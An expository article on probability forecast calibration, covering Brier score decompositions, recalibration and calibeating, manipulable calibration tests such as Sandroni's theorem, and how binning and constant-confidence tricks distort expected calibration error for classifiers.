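Miscalibration is often easier to fix than a lack of resolution. Suppose it rains on a fraction $q_k$ of the days on which a forecaster says $p_k$. On those days, covering the site costs c and leaving it uncovered costs $q_k$ on average. Replacing each $p_k$ with $q_k$ leads every builder to the cheaper option, whatever their c. Schervish also showed this result, that the recalibrated forecaster does at least as well as the original in every cost-loss problem. In the example, recalibration turns C into A, which lowers the cost at c = 0.25 from 0.275 to 0.25 and leaves the cost at c = 0.5 unchanged.

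No relabelling can do the same for B, because relabelling can merge groups of days but never split them.

DeGroot and Fienberg illustrate the difference by averaging the forecasts of someone who is always right with those of someone who always gives the base rate. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the average is not. With a base rate of 0.6, the average is 0.8 on every wet day and 0.3 on every dry day, which gives a Brier score of 0.06. But anyone who has seen past results can tell that 0.8 means certain rain and 0.3 means none, and relabelling them as 1 and 0 reduces the score to zero. By contrast, picking one of two calibrated forecasters at random each day preserves calibration, but the mixture cannot be more refined than both of the original forecasters.

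To gain resolution, forecaster A needs information that separates days with the same forecast. A second forecaster, B, can supply it, even if B is less refined than A. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that A can be sufficient for B while B still knows something that A does not. An analyst can use both by grouping days by their pair of forecasts, so that all the days when A says 90% and B says 40% form one group. Splitting groups this way never reduces resolution measured on the same days, but it leaves fewer days in each group. If every forecaster uses 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, two forecasters can produce 121 pairs of forecasts and four can produce 14,641 combinations. Estimating the frequency of rain in each group then takes far more data.

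### Calibeating

The recalibration described so far uses frequencies that are known only after all the results are in. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) asked whether someone could make the same correction day by day, without knowing future results. They define "calibeating" a forecaster as beating the forecaster's Brier score by at least their reliability term.

Whenever the original forecaster gives a probability, their rule forecasts the share of rainy days among the earlier days on which the forecaster gave that same probability. If C has said 1.0 on ten earlier days and it rained on nine of them, the rule gives 0.9 the next time C says 1.0. The first time a probability appears, the rule can give any forecast.

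The rule works because the average so far soon becomes almost as good as the final average. For a sequence of outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$ within one group, let $\bar{y}_i$ be the average of the first i. Foster and Hart use the identity

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\bar{y}_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n \left(1-\frac{1}{i}\right)(y_i-\bar{y}_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final average from the start. The rule's total squared error is the same as the right side without the factor (1 − 1/i). The penalty for not knowing the future is therefore at most 1/i on the i-th day in the group, and these penalties add up to no more than ln n + 1. For a forecaster who uses m different probabilities over t days, this gives

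$$\mathrm{BS}(\text{rule}) \;\le\; \text{refinement} + \frac{m(\ln t+1)}{t}.$$

The rule therefore removes the whole reliability term in the long run. This holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. It also holds if the original forecasts are phrases like "a red day" or "a nice day" instead of numbers, because the rule uses the forecasts only to group the days.

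The worst-case guarantee becomes useful only after many days of forecasts. C uses two probabilities and has a refinement of 0.15, so after 1,000 days the bound is about 0.166, worse than C's actual score of 0.16. If C keeps the same record for 2,000 days, the bound falls to about 0.159. In ordinary conditions the rule improves faster than the bound does. If C's 1,000 days came in random order and the rule started each group at 0.5, its Brier score would average about 0.153.

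The rule also has a weakness that does not show up in its Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart consider a forecaster who gives the same forecast every day while dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one. The rule's forecast, the average so far, is exactly one half before each dry day and just below it before each wet day. Someone who prepares for rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% would be wrong every day, while someone who always or never prepares would be wrong only half the time. The rule's Brier score still approaches the constant forecaster's refinement of 0.25, because its forecasts soon stay close to one half. Foster and Hart give a more complicated procedure that randomizes its forecasts slightly and groups days by both the original forecast and its own. This procedure is calibrated and, up to a small error, extends the calibeating guarantee to every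 bounded proper score, which covers every decision with limited stakes.

In the 2023 paper, Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. One reason is that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather. They also compare two forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate. The first gives a 50% chance of rain every day and is calibrated. The second gives 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day, which is miscalibrated but separates the days perfectly. The second forecaster, who understands the weather, gets the better Brier score, 0.0625 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

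### Users who take forecasts at face value

Recalibration helps only if someone does it. A builder who checks a forecast on a phone probably has no record of past forecasts, and would have to trust the number as given. Resolution then doesn't protect against bad labels. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, c is 0.5, and the forecaster says 0 before every wet day and 1 before every dry day. A builder who trusts these forecasts pays 0.80 a day, compared with 0.50 for one who follows B. A builder who noticed that the forecasts were backwards would pay only 0.30.

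Calibration limits how much these users can lose by taking forecasts at face value. Doing so leads to the wrong choice only when c lies between the stated probability $p_k$ and the observed frequency $q_k$. The resulting loss is the gap between c and $q_k$, which is no larger than the gap between $p_k$ and $q_k$. The average loss over all forecasts is therefore never more than the ECE. C has an ECE of 0.10, so nobody in the cost-loss problem can lose more than 0.10 a day by using C's numbers instead of correcting them, and the actual loss is at most 0.05.

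Foster and Hart prove a more general version in *Proper Calibeating*. Any decision can be turned into a proper score by scoring the forecaster on the result of acting on the forecast. The reliability term of that score equals the user's regret, which is how much better the user could have done by responding differently to the same forecasts. If the ordinary reliability term approaches zero, so does the regret of every user with limited stakes. Resolution lacks this property, because one forecaster can have more of it than another under one proper score and less under a different one, as with D and E.

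The guarantee compares the user only with people who have the same forecasts. B gives the same forecast every day, and when c is 0.5, the best response to it is to cover the site every day. A builder who follows B therefore has no regret in this sense, but still pays 0.10 a day more than one who follows A.

*Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a different situation, in which someone asks an expert about a single event and must decide how far to change their own opinion. The paper suggests that neither calibration nor refinement can be usefully defined without reference to the person making the decision. This objection is reasonable when there is no long record of forecasts from which to calculate observed frequencies. When a forecaster has a long record, as weather services do, the frequencies are the same for everyone who consults that forecaster.

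### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed the best-known principle for combining the two qualities, which is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration has to come first because anyone can produce sharp forecasts by always saying 0 or 1. Maximizing sharpness then rules out settling for the base rate, which, as Gneiting and Raftery note, often lacks sharpness.

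Gneiting and colleagues conjectured the principle. According to Pohle, Alexander Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 after specifying the kind of calibration it needs. For yes-or-no events, this is the definition used here. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) explains why sharpness is desirable in calibrated forecasts. If one calibrated forecaster's probabilities are more spread out than another's, the extra spread reflects more information. "More spread out" has a precise meaning here, which corresponds to DeGroot and Fienberg's ordering.

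The precise sense matters because a forecaster whose forecasts have a higher variance isn't necessarily better for everyone. E is sharper than D by this measure, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.09, but builders whose c is between one third and two thirds do better with D.

Pohle's objection that forecasters may have to trade some calibration for resolution also applies here. Applying the principle strictly would mean choosing B over C, even though C is cheaper for every builder whose c is between 0.3 and 0.9. Recalibrating both forecasters before comparing them avoids this problem, because C then matches A. Bröcker proved that, under every strictly proper score, the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast derived from the original.

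## How can a forecaster with no information look calibrated?

On the 1,000 questions, B is perfectly calibrated because B knows the base rate and states it every time. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the outcomes, replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never raises the ECE, with or without bins, or either of two smoother calibration measures that theorists use. For example, C says 1.0 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, which averages 0.6. Saying 0.6 every time would make C's forecasts identical to B's, lowering C's ECE from 0.10 to zero but raising C's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.24.

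The proof for ECE takes one line. With $p_k$, $q_k$ and $w_k$ for the forecast, the observed frequency and the share of questions in group k,

$$\sum_k w_k\,|p_k-q_k| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_k w_k\,(p_k-q_k)\Bigr| = |\bar{p}-\bar{y}|.$$

The left side is the original ECE. The right side is the gap between the average forecast and the base rate, which is the ECE of a forecaster who always gives the average forecast. Forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low cancel out only on the right side.

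Similar reasoning works for the distance to calibration, one of the smoother measures. This distance is roughly the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. The average of any calibrated set of forecasts equals the base rate, so the forecasts must move by at least $|\bar{p}-\bar{y}|$ on average. A constant forecast needs to move by exactly this amount. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can therefore look better calibrated by always forecasting their average instead.

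A forecaster who gives the same probability every time doesn't need to know the base rate exactly. Forecasting 0.58 on all 1,000 questions would give an ECE of only 0.02, and an estimate from 1,000 similar past questions would typically be about that close to the base rate.

### Flipping the questions

Someone who controls the wording of the questions doesn't need the base rate at all. Before each question, toss a fair coin. On heads, ask "Will it rain tomorrow?", and on tails, ask "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Then always answer 50%. If y is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, the chance that the answer is yes is

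$$\tfrac12\,y+\tfrac12\,(1-y)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever the weather. The answers are therefore as random as the coin tosses, even if it rains every day. Over n questions, the ECE averages about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.04 for 100 questions and 0.013 for 1,000.

Question writers can produce the same effect by accident. For a match that cannot end in a draw, a writer can ask "Will the Reds beat the Blues?" or "Will the Blues beat the Reds?" If the writer chooses at random which team to name first, someone who knows nothing about either team will be calibrated by always answering 50%.

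Flipping a question to its opposite does not improve the Brier score of a forecaster who always says 50%, because that forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. It doesn't change other forecasters' Brier scores either, because a 70% chance of rain becomes a 30% chance of dry weather, which has the same squared error.

Random flipping can change the ECE, however. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on half the days, when it rains 90% of the time, and 20% on the other half, when it rains 30% of the time. Every forecast is ten points too low, so the ECE is 0.10. After random flipping, half of the 80% forecasts are about rain, and the answer is yes 90% of the time. The other half are about dry weather on days when the forecaster gave rain a 20% chance, and the answer is yes 70% of the time. Together, the 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Similarly, the 20% forecasts come true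 20% of the time, so the ECE falls to about zero. The Brier score stays at 0.16, but the forecaster's bias now counts towards refinement instead of the reliability term.

### An image classifier with constant confidence

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant forecast on real classifiers. Their main test used a vision transformer, a type of neural network, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They fitted corrections on 10,000 images and tested on another 40,000.

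Their method, "mean replacement", keeps the class the network chose for each image but replaces its confidence in that class with the network's overall accuracy on the 10,000 images. It divides the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. They compared this with three standard corrections, histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the original probability rises. All values in the table except accuracy are multiplied by 100.

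| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement is the best method in the table by accuracy and ECE. Accuracy depends only on which class the network chooses, and mean replacement doesn't change that. When the confidence is the same for every image, ECE depends only on how closely it matches the overall accuracy. The ECE of 0.18 means only that the network's accuracy on the two sets of images differed by 0.18 percentage points.

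Neither figure shows whether the network is more confident when it is right. After mean replacement, every image has the same confidence, so no one could use it to pick out the most doubtful images to check by hand. Chidambaram and Ge point out that AUROC would also detect the trick. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so constant confidence gives 0.5.

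Constant confidence causes only part of the rise in log loss. The leftover probability is split evenly among the other 999 classes, so when the network chooses the wrong class, the right one gets only about 0.00015. This even split accounts for about 1.03 of the total log loss of 1.45. Chidambaram and Ge warn that someone could adjust the other probabilities more cleverly. Keeping the network's original ranking of those classes, for example, would probably give a lower log loss.

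They repeated the test with three other networks on ImageNet and with a smaller network on each of two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mean replacement had the lowest ECE in all five tests, between 0.07 and 0.34. Temperature scaling came second in all five, between 0.72 and 4.97. Mean replacement raised the log loss by 32% to 124% compared with the uncorrected network.

Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers, including two early studies of language models from 2020, that reported only accuracy, ECE and closely related metrics. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed, but they recommend reporting log loss or squared error as well.

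Some later papers acknowledge the problem but respond in different ways. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate groups of classifiers, warns that a classifier that ignores its inputs can have an ECE of zero, and reports ECE in an appendix. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives a similar warning about uniformly high confidence, but keeps ECE because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) proposes a new measure that combines calibration with how useful the confidence is for decisions.

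Others still compare methods without a proper score. One table in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) compares recalibration methods by ECE, accuracy, the share of changed labels and the p-value of a calibration test. A milder form of mean replacement can also happen by accident. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), temperature scaling reduced a language model's ECE by lowering its confidence on every question, but the confidence still did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

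### When nobody knows the base rate

A constant forecast looks calibrated only if the forecaster knows the base rate or can flip the questions. If the question is always "Will it rain tomorrow?" and the weather can follow any pattern, a forecaster who says 50% every day would be badly calibrated in a place where it always rains.

Any forecasting rule without a random element can fail, even one that learns from past weather. Foster and Hart (2021) credit this general point to Dawid (1982) and Oakes (1985), and give a simple example in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. In the example, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. The observed frequency of rain is then 100% for every forecast below 50% and zero for every other forecast. Every gap is at least 0.5, so the ECE is too, however long the forecaster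 continues.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not today's random draw. The forecaster can then make the calibration error as small as desired in the long run, whatever the weather.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of later work, explains why such a method must exist. It treats forecasting as a game in which the opponent tries to raise the forecaster's calibration error. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest allowed forecast and be calibrated apart from the rounding. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of the announcements makes no difference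 in a finite game of this kind when both sides can randomize. The forecaster must therefore have a randomized method that does just as well against every weather pattern, though this argument doesn't show how to find it.

### Hedging between neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Hart describe a method simple enough to carry out by hand. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast c, the forecaster keeps a running total G(c), the number of wet days that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If 18 of the 50 days with a forecast of 30% were wet, then G(0.3) = 18 − 15 = 3, because 30% of 50 is 15. If 14 of the 50 days with a forecast of 40% were wet, then G(0.4) = 14 − 20 = −6.

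Each day, the forecaster follows these steps:

1. If any forecast has a total of exactly zero, use it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, where the lower one has a positive total and the higher one has a negative total. Such a pair always exists, because the total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that satisfy $p_1G(c_1)+p_2G(c_2)=0$.

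In the example, the forecaster says 30% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0.

To see why this works, consider the sum of the squares of all the totals. If the forecast is c and the outcome is a (1 for rain and 0 for no rain), G(c) changes by a − c, and the sum of squares changes by

$$2\,G(c)\,(a-c)+(a-c)^2.$$

The last term is never more than 1, which is too small to matter in the long run. The expected value of G(c)(a − c) is

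$$p_1G(c_1)(a-c_1)+p_2G(c_2)(a-c_2) = p_1G(c_1)(c_2-c_1).$$

The right side doesn't contain the outcome a, so the opponent can't affect the expected value. In the example, the expected value is 2/3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.2 whether or not it rains. If the opponent knew that the forecast would be 30%, rain would make it 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The expected value is small because the two forecasts are close together, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

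A slight variant uses the average error after each forecast instead of the total. Foster and Hart prove that its expected ECE is at most 1/(2N) in the long run when forecasts are spaced 1/N apart. This bound is 0.05 for steps of ten percentage points and 0.005 for steps of one. No method restricted to the same forecasts can guarantee less. For example, if it rained on 5% of days at random, a forecaster limited to steps of ten points would always be at least five points off.

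Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the method repairs the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. Suppose the two kinds of day that A can tell apart, with a 90% and a 30% chance of rain, come in random order. A forecaster who hedges has only the past record, which gives no information about which kind comes next. In the long run, their expected Brier score would be at least 0.24, which is B's score, compared with 0.15 for A.

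Randomizing is necessary only because ECE scores forecasts of 49% and 51% separately. Suppose a forecaster alternates between them, and the opponent makes it rain after every 49% and stay dry after every 51%. Each forecast is off by about 50 percentage points, but the average forecast is 50% and it rains half the time. Foster and Hart show that if the scorer smoothly blends the records of nearby forecasts, a forecaster can guarantee calibration without randomizing, even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

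Foster and Hart suggest this may help explain why many public forecasters are well calibrated. By June 2019, the website FiveThirtyEight had given about a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes in politics and sport, and 9% of them had happened. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters hedge on purpose, and they note that people also judge forecasters by their Brier scores.

Poor calibration is still a bad sign. In their survey, Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on experts who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

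### Stricter calibration tests

An inspector could look for patterns that the overall calibration error misses. Suppose the weather always alternates between two dry days and two wet days. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered days and on the even-numbered days. But an inspector who checked only the days that come right after two dry days would find that it rained on 100% of them.

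Adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, Lehrer (2001) considers rules that use past weather to decide which days to check. On those days, the inspector compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. Lehrer proves that a forecaster who knows the rules but nothing about the weather can pass any countable list of them at once. The list can even include every rule that a computer program could apply, although no computer program could then produce the forecasts.

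The inspector gains nothing by drawing a rule at random and keeping it secret, as long as the forecaster knows the probabilities of the draw. Lehrer's method resembles hedging because each day's forecast tends to offset the errors built up under the different rules. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to rules that also take the forecasts into account, according to Foster and Vohra's survey.

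These results guarantee only that the forecasts will eventually match the past record. They don't guarantee that the next forecast will be any good.

### Sandroni's theorem

Perhaps a test based on something other than calibration would do better. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni showed that a very wide class of tests has the same weakness. Foster and Vohra's survey describes two properties that seem essential in a practical test:

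- It reaches a verdict after a finite number of days.
- It passes anyone who states the true probabilities with a high probability, such as 95%.

Sandroni proved that, for any test with both properties, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use a randomized strategy to pass with essentially the same probability, whatever the weather.

The proof also uses the minimax theorem. If the opponent announced a random way of choosing the weather, the forecaster could calculate the true probabilities from it, state them and pass the test. By the theorem, the order of announcements makes no difference, so some randomized strategy must also work against an opponent who announces nothing. As with Lehrer's rules, keeping the test secret doesn't stop the forecaster from passing, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests.

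A requirement to beat a fixed benchmark can be just as easy to meet. In one test from Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, forecasters pass if they gave the actual sequence of weather a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence happens, so the chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024 whatever the weather, although the margin is only about 0.1%. Someone who knew that the true chance of rain was 50% every day, and said so, would tie with the benchmark and fail.

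Foster and Vohra point out that a tester can't instead check whether the forecaster's log loss is as low as possible, because the minimum depends on the true probabilities, which the tester doesn't know. They conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show whether one forecaster's probabilities are true.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass when the test has more time, if the test uses only the forecasts actually made. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed this for tests that must reject a bad forecaster in finite time but may take forever to accept a good one. Eran Shmaya later showed it for tests that may also take forever to reject a bad one.

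### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

To escape these results, a tester has to give something up, such as relying on daily forecasts alone. In *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) ask the forecaster to state in advance a probability for every possible future, including the forecasts they would make after weather that never happens.

For each such forecast, their test picks a set of weather sequences that has probability 1 under the forecast but is small in a topological sense. The forecaster passes only if the actual sequence is in the set. An expert who states the true probabilities passes with probability 1. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomizes, they are certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences. Dekel and Feinberg also give a version in which any rejection happens in finite time and an expert has only a small chance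 of being rejected.

Pomatto gives a simpler test with the same basic idea, using white and black swans. It also works with wet and dry days:

1. The forecaster submits a complete forecast.
2. The tester finds a number n large enough that, according to this forecast, there is less than a 1% chance that the first n days will all be wet and a dry day will follow at some later time.
3. The tester rejects the forecaster if exactly that happens.

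An expert has less than a 1% chance of failing. Suppose an ignorant forecaster chooses at random from a finite list of forecasts, each with its own n. If the number of rainy days before the first dry day is at least the largest n, every forecast on the list fails, so the ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a pass.

This protection is weak in practice, because everyone passes if a dry day comes early. More elaborate versions ensure that, whatever the weather has been so far, it could continue in a way that makes the ignorant forecaster fail. Failure may still be unlikely, because a topologically large set of weather sequences can have a very low probability. Pomatto notes that the possibility of certain failure would deter an ignorant forecaster who judges a strategy by its worst case and loses something by failing, but one willing to take a chance might still take the test.

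Foster and Vohra note in their survey that the tests can also take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster, and that how long depends on the forecaster. Dekel and Feinberg's proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test that doesn't need it.

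The survey describes two other ways to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. One, from Lance Fortnow and Vohra, limits the forecaster's computing power. Their test treats the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, and it fails anyone who doesn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. The test runs quickly because checking a factorization is easy. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by finding the factors, which is thought to be very hard for large numbers.

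Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Jonathan Weinstein instead limited the kinds of weather the test allows for. They assumed that a forecaster can learn the pattern from data and will eventually have little left to learn. In their test, the forecaster must name a date by which they will know enough to make sharp predictions of long-run frequencies. An uninformed forecaster can't pass, but an expert may fail if the weather breaks the assumption.

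### Comparing forecasters with each other

People often choose between forecasters instead of judging one alone. Comparing them doesn't help expose an ignorant forecaster who knows both the rival's method and how the judge will compare the two. The rival's forecasts are then part of a known test, and Foster and Vohra point out that the earlier results still apply. This argument doesn't hold when the ignorant forecaster can't predict the rival's forecasts.

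Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other makes. Suppose A competes with someone who hedges, and the days with a 90% and a 30% chance of rain again come in random order. The hedger's forecasts will mostly stay close to 60%. Among the days when the hedger says 60%, it rains on 90% of those when A says 90% and on 30% of those when A says 30%. A is calibrated in both groups, and the hedger is wrong by 30 points in both. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test when a rival knows the true probabilities.

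Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If one of them knows the truth, their test can identify that forecaster with any desired reliability in a fixed number of days, and it uses only the forecasts actually made. Let P(s) be the true probability of a sequence s, and Q(s) the probability that the uninformed forecaster gave it. The expected value of their ratio is

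$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)} = \sum_s Q(s) \le 1.$$

A ratio that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most 10% of the time. So the uninformed forecaster has at most a 10% chance of giving the actual sequence at least ten times the probability that the informed forecaster did.

The informed forecaster pulls ahead at a rate that depends on resolution. Under the log score, A's resolution is 0.205 a day and B's is zero. Since both are calibrated, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows by an average of 0.205 a day in A's favour. The ratio is typically about 8 after ten days and about 470 after 30, compared with the 0.1% margin in Pomatto's example.

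These comparisons work because one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests meant to identify such a forecaster, and found that when nobody knows the true probabilities, forecasters can still pass by producing false forecasts independently of each other, however the data turn out. Winning such a comparison therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows the true probabilities.

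## How much does a calibration score depend on the bins?

The choice of bins can raise or lower an estimate of ECE. Wide bins can hide real errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. Narrow bins hold few forecasts, so chance differences between forecast and outcome look like miscalibration.

### Errors that cancel inside a wide bin

Suppose a forecaster gives a 62% chance of rain on half of all days and 68% on the other half. It rains on 85% of the days with a 62% forecast and on 45% of the days with a 68% forecast. Each forecast is off by 23 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.23. But an analyst who uses ten bins of equal width puts both forecasts in the bin from 60% to 70%. The average forecast in that bin is 65% and it rains on 65% of the days, so the binned ECE is zero.

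These errors can be expensive. If covering a building site costs 0.65 and rain on an uncovered site costs 1, a builder who trusts the forecasts leaves the site uncovered on the wetter days and covers it on the drier ones, at an average cost of 0.75 a day. Covering the site every day would cost 0.65, and a builder who knew the observed frequencies would pay 0.55.

With unlimited data, merging bins never raises the ECE, for the same reason that replacing all forecasts with their average never does. In an example from Chatterjee and Barber's *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), forecasts range evenly from 20% to 80%. The true chance of rain is 20 points above the forecast, then 20 points below, and this pattern repeats 25 times across the range. Without binning, the ECE is 0.20. With five equal bins, each bin contains exactly five repetitions, so the errors cancel and the binned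 ECE is zero. Measuring the full error would take 50 bins lined up with the pattern, which the analyst doesn't know. Such rapid reversals are probably rare. Chatterjee and Barber note that for standard classifiers, the gap between the forecast and the true chance usually varies more gradually.

### The terms that binning adds to the Brier score

Binning also breaks Murphy's equation. In the 62%-or-68% example, the binned reliability and resolution terms are both zero, and the uncertainty term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The Brier score is 0.2404, which is 0.0129 higher than the equation gives.

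Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found the missing terms. Within a bin, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance includes the variance of the outcomes, which Murphy's equation covers, and two terms that it leaves out:

$$\frac1n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(p_i-\bar p_k)^2\;-\;\frac2n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(p_i-\bar p_k)(y_i-\bar y_k).$$

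The left-hand sum is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, and the right-hand sum is twice their covariance with the outcomes. Both are zero when all the forecasts in each bin are equal. In the example, the variance is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the covariance is −0.03 × 0.20 = −0.006, so the extra terms add 0.0009 − 2(−0.006) = 0.0129 and bring the total to the Brier score.

Higher forecasts usually go with more events, so the covariance is usually positive, and the extra terms then lower the total. Stephenson and colleagues used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins, Murphy's three terms added up to as much as 25% more. That larger total is the score users would get if the forecaster published only the average forecast for each bin. Stephenson and colleagues recommend counting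 the two extra terms as part of resolution, because doing so made their resolution figures much less sensitive to the number of bins.

### Noise in narrow bins

Now suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes n forecasts, all close to 50%, and an analyst sorts them into m bins of equal size. Each bin holds n/m forecasts, so the observed frequency in a bin has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n/m}} = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

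A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. The expected binned ECE is therefore about

$$0.80\times0.5\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} = 0.40\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

although the true ECE is zero. For 1,000 forecasts, this gives the first two values below. The last two are exact, because the approximation is less accurate when a bin holds only a few forecasts.

| Bins | Forecasts in each bin | Expected binned ECE |
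|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

Using four times as many bins doubles the false error, and halving it takes four times as much data. With ten bins, reducing it to 0.01 would take 16,000 forecasts. If the analyst squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values, the false error grows in proportion to the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber calculate that it is then about m/(6n) for m bins and n calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

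Noise inflates the estimate most when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because chance can only make a true gap of zero look bigger. When the true gap in a bin is large, chance makes it look smaller about as often as bigger. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues confirmed this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022), using simulations based on the outputs of real image classifiers. They also found that detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 forecasts, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be reliably detected.

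A binned ECE can be too low or too high, because cancellation lowers the estimate and noise raises it. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size. That number also depends on the true calibration curve, which the analyst is trying to measure.

### Rankings that flip

The noise in a bin depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy in that bin. This is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time, so more accurate models have less noise in their ECE. Because this noise biases the ECE by different amounts for different models, changing the bins can change how the models rank. The bins would matter less if every model had the same bias.

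Suppose two models each classify 10,000 images. Model X always has a confidence of about 97% and is right 95% of the time, so its true ECE is 0.02. Model Y always has a confidence of about 70% and is right 70% of the time, so its true ECE is zero. With bins of equal size, the expected estimates are:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True ECE | 0.020 | 0 |
| Binned ECE, 20 bins | 0.020 | 0.016 |
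| Binned ECE, 2,000 bins | 0.066 | 0.173 |

Model Y looks better calibrated with 20 bins and much worse with 2,000, when each bin has only five images.

Real models show the same reversal. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared a family of networks on ImageNet after temperature scaling. ECE varied almost linearly with the error rate, but whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. In *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100. They saved versions of six networks throughout training and tested them on 10,000 images. The versions with a better log loss had a higher ECE with 20 bins but a lower ECE with 2,000. They also built a binned measure that ranks calibrated forecasters consistently whatever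 the number of bins.

The order can also change over a smaller range of bin counts. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods for one network on CIFAR-10 using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement between rankings was 0.37 with bins of equal width and 0.59 with bins that each held the same number of forecasts.

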